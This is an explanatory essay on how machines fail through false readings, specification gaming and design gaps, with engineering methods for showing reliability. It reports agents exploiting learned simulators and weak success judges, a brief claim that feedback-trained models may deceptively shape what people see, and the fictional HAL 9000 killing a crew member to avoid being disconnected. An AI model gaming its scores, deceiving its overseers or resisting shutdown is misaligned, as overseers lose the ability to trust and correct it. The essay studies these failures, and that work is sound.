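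A program trained in a learned simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which a program learned to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network's imitation of it. The program found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from shooting or put out their fireballs as they formed, which would not have worked in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result to such simulators. For ordinary rewards, a designer who restricts a program to a finite list of policies can generally find some imperfect score that is safe. The paper gives no such guarantee for imperfect simulators. This matters for robots because developers increasingly train them in learned simulators to save time on real hardware.

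It is harder to say how vulnerable current robot systems are. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge whether a robot has succeeded, notes that the only reports of how well each program resists hacking come from its developers. Their tests may well miss weaknesses that a long search would find.

### Does "gaming" imply intent?

People often object that words such as "gaming" and "cheating" attribute motives to a process that has none. They are right about the radio, because evolution copied circuits that scored well, and nothing in the process represented an oscillator or a deception. The hand probably drifted in front of the camera by chance, and the evaluators' choices then made that movement more common.

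Dharna and colleagues write that agents that collected points in the game *NetHack* without pursuing its main goal "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Yet they also write that training on human judgement can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees", which shows how easily a description of a result can become a description of a motive.

The formal definition avoids this problem because it refers only to scores and outcomes. Intent still matters for blame. Volkswagen's employees knew the purpose of the test and hid what they were doing, so a criminal penalty made sense, but punishing an evolutionary algorithm would achieve nothing.

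For an engineer choosing a safeguard, it matters more whether anything will keep optimising against it. A finished circuit can't respond to a new test, but a learner can if training continues with that test as part of its score. Volkswagen's engineers could too, and the company added the steering check to some cars after California had begun investigating.

### Checking the outcome separately

An independent measurement works best if it isn't part of the score. If the householder adds a second thermometer to the boiler program's score, the program may find a way to warm that one too, but it gets no feedback to exploit if the householder just reads the thermometer once a week without scoring it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly advises developers to log real measures of the task separately from the training reward. In its example, a drone rewarded for covering users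 with a signal hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. Developers could see this in a log of battery levels even as the reward rose.

*No Free Checker* proposes an audit of this kind for robots. At each stage of training, a separate panel of judging programs would assess the robot's movements. If the training score rises but the panel's assessment doesn't, the developers should suspect that the robot is exploiting the score. The survey notes that in work on language models, the gap between the two measures widens the longer a model trains with a weak judge, so a late check is more likely to reveal the gap but leaves more training to redo.

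Field tests have to be varied as well as independent. On a trip of almost 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit, but it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, so an inspector who tested only there would have found no violation. If a system misbehaves on a fraction *c* of trips, the chance that *n* randomly chosen trips all miss it is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. A system that misbehaves on 90% of trips would go undetected in two trips only 1% of the time. If it misbehaves on 10%, an inspector needs 29 trips to have a 95% chance of catching it.

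After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests to look for defeat devices, the legal term for software of this kind (Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*). The International Council on Clean Transportation reported in 2014 that European officials were already working on adding road tests to the approval process.

Inspectors can also examine the software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for code that compares a drive with known test schedules. It took less than two minutes per version on average and found potential defeat devices in 406 of the 924 versions it analysed, although only 333 of those had an active test profile. The program looks for stored curves of the schedules, so it would miss a timer like Fiat's, whereas a road test doesn't depend on how the software recognises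 the laboratory.

When a designer can't get an independent measurement, it may help to have the program choose at random among the high-scoring plans instead of always taking the top one, as Everitt and colleagues suggest. Suppose 1,000 plans score well, ten of them only because of a false reading. A random choice picks one of those ten 1% of the time, whereas the top-scoring plan may well be one of them. But a random choice is also unlikely to pick the best genuine plan.

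A clear gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't show whether a manufacturer broke the rules. British, German and French authorities later tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit that they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. On average, the cars emitted more than six times the limit. The manufacturers didn't deny that their software reduced the emission controls, but claimed it qualified for legal exemptions.

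## What do stories about machines with false readings show?

Fiction often gives a misbehaving machine a mind, but many stories also describe the machine's inputs and rules clearly enough for an engineer to examine. These stories are useful as thought experiments because each one isolates a mechanism that an accident report usually describes alongside many others. They can't show how real machines fail, since the author decides what happens.

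### HAL and its twin

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. It predicts that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours. The astronaut Dave Bowman retrieves the unit and finds nothing wrong with it. Mission Control runs the problem on an identical computer, which indicates that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error.

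As with two disagreeing vanes, the conflict alone doesn't show which computer is wrong. Bowman's test is a different kind of evidence, but a part that will fail in three days may work perfectly today. HAL suggests putting the unit back and waiting for it to fail. This is a good test, since HAL is wrong if the unit still works after three days. The main drawback is that the ship may briefly lose contact with Earth.

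HAL's argument for its own prediction is much weaker. As Mind Matters (2026) points out, HAL declares itself free from error several times. Suppose that 9000-series computers had checked healthy units 10,000 times without a false warning. A computer that averages three false warnings per 10,000 checks would have a 5% chance of that record. If real faults occur once in 10,000 checks, three out of four of its warnings would be false.

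The crew never finish the test. Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole agree to disconnect HAL if the unit proves healthy, but HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips. When Poole goes outside to put the unit back, HAL uses a space pod to kill him. Idyllopus Press observes that the audience then largely forgets the prediction, and whether the unit would have failed no longer matters. For an engineer, the test lacked the safeguard of independence, because HAL also controlled the pods, doors and life support of the people testing it.

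An early script had a second, benevolent HAL that tried to thwart its evil twin, according to The Register's *2001* (2018). The crew would have had an ally, but they would still have needed a way to tell which computer to believe.

HAL's breakdown has two main explanations. Kubrick said in an interview that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* also gives the explanation found in the sequel, *2010*, and in early drafts of the script, where the authorities on Earth had ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts, which conflicted with its basic programming. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL's mistakes begin with this conflict, and its false warning is about the link that Earth uses to monitor its performance.

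The second explanation is closer to a real specification error. The computer is required both to report accurately to the crew and to deceive them, so no program can satisfy both requirements when the crew ask about the mission. This explanation might also account for the different answer from the twin on Earth, if nobody had told that computer to keep a secret from its users. The film gives the explanation some support, because a recording that plays after Bowman disconnects HAL reveals that only HAL, of those on board, had known the mission's purpose.

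HAL blames human error, and he would have been right in *Eden*, a novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. At the start of the book, a rocket crashes because of an error in the calculations. Ziemian (2025) explains in *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* that the computer plotting the course could not make a mistake itself, but had received wrong data. Lem soon drops the subject, because the crash destroys the ship's machines.

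### A bomb that learns to doubt

In Carpenter and O'Bannon's 1974 comedy *Dark Star*, a ship destroys unstable planets with talking bombs. *‘Dark Star’ and Staring into the Cosmic Abyss* (Klaes, 2017) reads the film as a satire on the themes of *2001*. At first, the film's bomb believes whatever it receives, which is the opposite of HAL's problem.

In the longer version of the film, malfunctions twice send Bomb 20 a false order to deploy. The ship's computer talks it back into the bomb bay both times, but the second time the bomb warns that it won't be persuaded again. Two false orders should make the bomb distrust the next order to deploy, but it becomes less willing to accept a correction instead.

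The third order is genuine. The crew arm the bomb above a planet, but a laser accident has damaged the release mechanism, so the bomb stays attached to the ship with its timer running. The crew order it to disarm, and it replies that it will detonate at the programmed time. Its rule doesn't require it to have left the ship first. Real shells and bombs commonly have a fuze that arms only after a physical sign of launch, such as strong acceleration.

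The crew also had ways to avoid the emergency. Talby, a crew member, noticed the malfunction early, but his commander, Doolittle, told him that they would find out what it was when it went bad. A fail-safe lock could have stopped the bomb, but with about a minute left nobody could find the key.

Doolittle floats out to the bomb and uses philosophy to get it to agree that it knows the outside world only through electrical impulses from its sensors, so it has no proof that the order to detonate was real. The bomb answers that it also has no proof the order was false. With seconds left, it decides to think further and returns to the bay.

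Waiting is the right decision, but Doolittle's argument is a poor reason for it. The crew expect the planet to stay in its orbit for another 12,000 rotations, so a short delay would do almost no harm, while a mistaken detonation would kill them all. If killing the crew is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the bomb should explode only if it is more than 99.9% sure that exploding is right. It can be less sure than that without doubting that the universe exists.

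Doolittle's argument applies equally to every input, so it can't help Bomb 20 tell a bad one from a good one. When the crew try to give the bomb new orders, it replies "You are false data" and ignores them. It concludes that only it exists, announces "Let there be light" and explodes inside the ship. Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, doubted the Soviet missile warning because of specific evidence, such as the small number of missiles.

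Bomb 20 has tightened its threshold until it rejects every reading, so it has no missed detections but raises a false alarm on every good reading. A machine that rejects its readings still acts, and its default determines how. HAKUTO-R's lander rejected its rangefinder and kept descending according to its own estimate. Bomb 20 falls back on its one purpose, which is to explode. A safer design would disarm the bomb whenever it had no trusted input.

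### Too many checks

Doubt can also be harmful when each check is reasonable. In Lem's story "Ananke" (1971), the pilot Pirx sees a new ship, the *Ariel*, crash while landing on Mars under computer control, and joins the committee investigating it. According to Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, he traces the cause to Cornelius, a retired commander and obsessive perfectionist who had trained the software. Cornelius had set the computer far more tasks than it could handle at the critical moment of the landing.

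A landing computer has to finish each round of calculations before the next readings arrive. Suppose readings come every 50 milliseconds, steering takes 20 of those, and each check takes half a millisecond. That leaves time for 60 checks. If the trainer insists on 100, each round takes 70 milliseconds and the computer falls another 20 milliseconds behind. After 100 rounds it is two seconds late. A ship descending at 30 m/s would then be steering by a height that is 60 metres too high, even though every reading was correct when taken and passed every check.

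During the first Moon landing in 1969, unexpected work from a radar interface overloaded the guidance computer. The software restarted and dropped the less important jobs so that the computer could keep up, and the landing continued. Apollo's programmers had prepared for this kind of trouble. *What the Errors Tell Us* (2018) recounts that their software had to detect an error and recover from it during flight.

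Leaving out checks is also risky, as Ariane 5's engineers found after they did so to save processor time. The designer has to decide which checks are worth the processor time at each stage of the flight, because neither checking everything nor saving processor time is a safe rule by itself.

Kirkus Reviews described the *Ariel*'s computer as having gone "neurotically haywire", and in Lem's story it does seem to acquire its trainer's disorder. The same behaviour can have a more ordinary cause, because a trainer who penalises every missed fault but never a late answer will produce software that checks too much, whatever the trainer's personality. The story is also unusual in having only one culprit, whereas several people's mistakes probably contributed to the loss of Mars Polar Lander.

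### Correct readings and no result

In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot fails without any false reading. Two men on Mercury send the robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the heat. Speedy's three laws require it to protect people from harm, obey orders and protect itself, in descending priority. But the men gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened the third law because Speedy was expensive. Gas near the selenium pool could damage the robot, so Speedy walks towards the pool until the danger balances the order, and then circles it.

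Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 2, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 100/*r*, where *r* is its distance in metres from the source of the gas. They balance when

2 = 100/*r*, so *r* = 50 metres.

The push is stronger than the pull inside this distance and weaker beyond it. Nothing stops Speedy from moving sideways, so it travels in a circle. If the selenium is 10 metres from the source, where the push is 10, only an order with a strength above 10 will get the robot there. The men first try to drive Speedy back by releasing chemicals that increase the danger, but it finds a new balance. In the formula, raising 100 to 150 moves the circle out to 75 metres.

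Real robots can get stuck for much the same reason. In one common method of navigation, the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it, and the robot stops if the attraction and repulsion cancel out before it arrives. The usual remedy, which Speedy lacks, is a check on progress. If the robot hasn't got closer to its goal after a reasonable time, it tries another route or asks for help.

Also, nobody has told Speedy that the men will die without the selenium, so the first law, which protects people, doesn't enter its calculation. One of the men, Powell, finally walks out into the dangerous heat where Speedy can see him. The first law then outweighs the other two, and the robot rescues him.

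In Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), an automatic house works almost perfectly after the family who lived there has died in a nuclear explosion, which left their silhouettes on an outside wall. It still makes breakfast, runs the baths and sends out robot mice to clean the floors. In the evening, the house asks Mrs McClellan which poem she would like. When no one answers, it says it will choose one at random because she has expressed no preference.

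The automated house in Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" treats missing data as a normal value. Silence could mean that Mrs McClellan doesn't mind which poem she hears, or that she is out, asleep or dead. The uneaten breakfast that the house throws away is further evidence. If a family skipped breakfast on one day in ten, independently from day to day, seven uneaten breakfasts in a row would happen by chance only once in 10 million weeks. The house could stop cooking whatever the reason, since even if the family were on holiday, nobody would be there to eat.

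In requirements terms, the program meets its specification, but its assumption that somebody lives in the house is false. After the family is dead, the routine keeps using water for baths and washing-up. This empties the reserve tank, so the sprinklers run dry when a fire starts.

### Motives and missing conditions

These stories mislead mainly by explaining a machine's behaviour through its state of mind. The table gives a more ordinary cause for each story, of the kind investigators have found in real accidents.

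| Machine | Explanation in or about the story | Possible cause without a motive |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | It can't accept that it is fallible | It must protect the mission, with no limit on how |
| Bomb 20 | It believes that it is alone in the universe | It has no safe default for when it rejects all its inputs |
| The *Ariel*'s computer | It has caught its trainer's obsession | It has more checks than it can finish in time |
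| Bradbury's house | It is almost paranoid about intruders | Its routine doesn't depend on anybody being at home |

"Runaround" is the exception, because Asimov explains the robot Speedy's circling by a balance between two rules. The conflict between those rules also makes Speedy act as if it were drunk.

Kubrick gave HAL emotions deliberately, so it would be unfair to call them a technical mistake. Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL* quotes him as saying that the film was about a world of machines with the same emotional potential as people. Bowman is more cautious in the film dialogue that Shmoop's *HAL (Douglas Rain)* reproduces. He says that HAL acts as if it had genuine emotions because its makers programmed it that way to make it easier to talk to, but he doesn't think anyone can say whether the feelings are real.

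The explanation for a machine's failure matters because it suggests a remedy. If pride caused HAL's breakdown, the remedy would be a humbler computer. Boeing's remedy for MCAS's repeated commands on Lion Air flight 610 was to change the conditions under which the software could act, though in a film those commands would look like a machine fighting its crew.

Fictional machines also tell people more about what they are doing than most real machines do. HAL announces its prediction, and Bomb 20 tells the crew exactly when it will explode and listens to their arguments against exploding. By contrast, the crew of Air France 447 got no message that their airspeed readings disagreed.

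Some television robots say "Does not compute" and break down when they meet a contradiction. Real machines can do something similar if they are designed to, as when Ariane 5's inertial units shut down after a number became too large. But many programs carry on. If a sensor's software divides zero by zero, the result is usually a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether that value is above, below or equal to another number comes out false. If the boiler controller receives this value as a temperature, the tests for "below 20" and "20 or above" both come out false, so it doesn't switch the boiler on or off. The boiler stays as it was, perhaps all night.

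## How can a system be shown to withstand sensor faults before it is used?

Suppose the householder rebuilds the heating controller and wants to know, before winter, whether a single fault could still overheat the room. The new controller uses two thermometers, A and B, on the same wall. It closes a relay, which powers the boiler, only if A reads below 20 °C and the readings differ by no more than 2 °C. A separate circuit compares the readings.

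### Four methods on one boiler

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each part can fail, then works out what each failure would do to the room.

| Part | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Either thermometer | Sticks at 17 °C | The boiler stops above 19 °C, so the room is slightly cool |
| Either thermometer | Sends nothing | The boiler stays off |
| Comparison circuit | Always reports agreement | None, until A sticks |
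| Relay | Its contacts weld shut | The boiler never stops and the room overheats |

The table shows that the relay alone can overheat the room. The householder adds a second relay in series so that either one can cut the power.

FMEA usually takes faults one at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations. A fault tree starts from the unwanted event instead. The engineer asks what could cause overheating, then what could cause each of those causes, and joins them with "and" or "or". The smallest combinations that are enough to cause the event are called minimal cut sets. With invented probabilities for one winter, the new design has three:

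| Combination | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both thermometers stick low | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| A sticks low and the comparison has failed | 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Both relays weld shut | 0.002 × 0.002 | 0.000004 |

The total is 0.000114, or about one winter in 8,800. This assumes the worst about two stuck thermometers, which is that their readings match.

A formal proof can cover every value that a faulty thermometer might send. Assume that at most one thermometer is faulty, that a healthy one is accurate to within 0.5 °C, and that the comparison and relays work. The boiler then never runs in a room at 22.5 °C or above:

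- If A is healthy, the boiler runs only when A reads below 20 °C, so the room is below 20.5 °C.
- If A is faulty, B is healthy. The boiler runs only when A reads below 20 °C and B is within 2 °C of it, so B reads below 22 °C and the room is below 22.5 °C.

This proof covers the rule, but the finished controller may not follow the rule exactly. Testers can check the real machine by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and watching what the machine does. Suppose a programmer has made the controller act only after ten minutes of continuous disagreement, to avoid false alarms. If a loose wire holds A at 17 °C for nine minutes in every ten, the check never triggers and the boiler runs 90% of the time. A tester would find this only by trying an intermittent fault, because a permanently stuck thermometer would trigger the check after ten minutes.

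*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which engineers combined several of these methods on a robot arm for catching space debris. They wrote 20 formal requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target in the right place, and checked them partly by proof and partly with monitors that ran alongside the robot's software. The monitors detected faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. Tests on physical hardware also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

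### The fault that nobody listed

Suppose someone hangs a curtain over both thermometers, trapping cold air from the window. Both thermometers correctly read 16 °C while the rest of the room is at 28 °C. The FMEA has no row for this because no part has failed, and the fault tree has no branch for it. The proof holds only if a healthy thermometer gives the room's temperature, and the tester had no reason to hang up a curtain. If this happens one winter in 1,000, the room is about ten times as likely to overheat as the fault tree predicts.

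The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes three ways aviation engineers search for shared causes of this kind. In zonal safety analysis, they examine what is installed close together in each part of the aircraft. In particular risk analysis, they consider outside events such as fire, lightning, leaking fluid and bird strikes. In common mode analysis, they look for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several supposedly independent parts. An engineer who asked what else could affect that wall might well think of the curtain. These searches add faults to the list, but they can't show that the list is complete.

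### How rare must a failure be?

Aviation regulators set the permitted probability of a failure by how bad its effects would be.

| Class | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in each aircraft's life | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft | 1 in 100,000 |
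| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times in the life of all aircraft of that type | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of all aircraft of that type | 1 in 1 billion |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a failure condition that could cause a fatal accident is derived from the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 such conditions, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

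The FAA does not accept a calculated probability alone. It does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, almost regardless of how unlikely the failure is, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also limits the probability of hidden faults that leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. In one of the agency's examples, a hidden fault arises four times per million hours and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 0.4%. The second failure is so rare that the probability of both is one in a billion per flight. The design still fails because the limit for the hidden fault is 0.1%. Checking every 250 hours would just meet that limit.

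A system can meet the probability limits and still have an accident. A gap in the voting rule led to injuries on Qantas flight 72, even though the probability of that failure was within the permitted limit.

### Why testing can't confirm the target

If a system fails at a constant rate *λ*, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). To have 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ*, the test must be long enough that a system with that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

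e^(−*λt*) = 0.05, so *t* ≈ 3/*λ*.

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that means 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit. A thousand units would still need 340 years. If one of them failed during the test, the total would rise to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. Strictly, any change to the software would restart the count.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same model with a target ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit that met this target would fail once every 1.14 million years on average. They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. For six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

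Experience in service isn't enough either. The 737 fleet has flown about 482 million hours in total, according to Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don't see* (2026). If a particular failure had never happened in that time, the formula would show only that its rate was probably below about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is six times the limit. Those hours also cover many versions of the aircraft.

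Redundancy can solve this problem only if the redundant programs fail independently. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that testers can measure, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But Knight and Leveson's experiment found that programs often fail together, and Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't establish that two programs are independent. If the programs failed together once in 10 million hours, testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years, yet the pair would be 1,000 times less reliable than they had calculated.

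### Written safety arguments

Designers therefore combine several weaker kinds of evidence. They measure how often individual parts fail, keep redundant parts physically separate, review the requirements and the code, and inject faults. This can require a lot of documentation. Boeing had to submit 31 system safety assessments for the 737-10, and one of its managers had seen an assessment 15,000 pages long. The result is still partly a matter of judgement. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of software reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

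A safety case puts the evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Its main advantage is that a reviewer can see which evidence each claim depends on.

A common criticism is that such a document can persuade without proving anything. The people who write it usually know the conclusion they need, so they may look harder for support than for counterexamples. A long argument also depends on many claims all being true. If there are 50 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them hold is about 61%.

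Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS depended on assumptions about pilots' responses that did not hold on two flights. A safety case is probably more trustworthy if it states what observations would refute each claim and someone outside the design team then looks for those observations.

### Why learned components are harder

The methods used on the boiler all need a statement of what each part should do. There is no complete statement of this kind for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. An FMEA can include the row "misses a pedestrian", but no part has broken, so there is no failure rate to look up. A proof can show that small changes to a picture won't change the network's answer, but not that the answer was right. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly says that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

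A network's average error rate can also be misleading, because its failures tend to cluster in conditions that were rare or missing in its data. Suppose a test uses a million pictures of pedestrians, 100 of them taken facing a low sun through dust. The network misses ten of those 100 and none of the rest, so its error rate is one in 100,000. A car that drives west on a dirt road every evening might encounter 5% of its pedestrians in those conditions. It would then miss one pedestrian in 200, 500 times the measured rate. If the test had left out those 100 pictures, the measured rate would have been zero.

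The misses also come in runs, because the next picture is taken a fraction of a second later in the same sun and dust. An engineer therefore can't multiply the error rates of successive pictures as if they were independent.

### Current guidance for cars and aircraft

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) says that two older standards are not sufficient for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as intended but not well enough. The paper recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083.

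UL 4600 is built around a safety case. Its third edition extended it to self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard lists points for developers to consider and covers physical damage to sensors. According to its scope, quoted in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add to the lists.

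ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI components in road vehicles. It covers how developers set safety requirements for these components, choose and check their data, and monitor them in use.

In aviation, EASA asks for evidence that a learned system works safely within a declared set of operating conditions. Developers must show that their data represents those conditions and that the system can handle inputs that weren't in its training data. They must also monitor the data for changes once the system is in service.

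Much of this guidance is still provisional. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August. The proposed issue also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. A separate proposal from November 2025 would turn the principles into detailed specifications under the EU's AI Act.

The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is late. A joint committee has been working on AI since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

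All this guidance makes developers state where their system should work and justify their choice of data, but it doesn't give them a way to measure the failure rate in conditions that nobody thought to include.

### Finding out why a car crashed

A failure rate tells engineers how often a car crashes, but not what made it crash on a particular occasion. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, developed a way to find out in simulation. They took 32 crashes in which a neural network had steered a car along a track with obstacles, and analysed each one as follows:

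1. Remove some of the obstacles and run the simulation again.
2. Check whether the car has the same crash, for example by hitting the same obstacle.
3. Repeat with other groups, and keep the smallest one that still produces that crash.

The second step matters because removing an obstacle can replace one crash with a different one. The method also ignores obstacles that the car's sensor never detected, since they can't have influenced the steering.

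Trying every group takes too long in a crowded scene, so the researchers developed a guided search. It removes obstacles at random to estimate which ones matter most, then tries those first. The table gives medians for a version that used 200 random trials.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Runs, trying every group | Runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
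| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search is slower in simple scenes but about three times faster in the most crowded ones. King's College London's announcement, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), puts the saving at "orders of magnitude". With 15 obstacles, a quicker version did need only about a tenth of the runs, but it typically identified nine or ten obstacles as responsible instead of three. The announcement's headline also says "now we know why they crash", although the researchers tested only simulated crashes.

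A follow-up, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), moved obstacles instead of just removing them. An obstacle's responsibility for the crash is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that avoids the crash. In one scene, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so the older method scored them all equally. The new scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three obstacles that could reproduce the crash by themselves scored highest. In two driving simulators, the new ranking generally led to an explanation in fewer runs.

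Suppose a car crashes in ten of 10,000 simulated runs. The 0.1% crash rate doesn't show whether the crashes share a cause. If the analysis finds the same arrangement of three obstacles behind eight of the ten, the engineers have a specific weakness to correct and a test that reproduces it. They still need statistics on how often real roads contain that arrangement, and the analysis doesn't reveal what went wrong inside the network. The analysis also requires a simulation that reproduces the crash, and a real collision, with other drivers and changing weather, is much harder to reproduce.

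Engineers could apply the same idea to sensor faults by correcting false readings and running the simulation again. They would have to test combinations of corrections. Suppose a dazzled camera and a rule that delays braking were each enough to cause a crash. Correcting only one would not prevent the crash, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.
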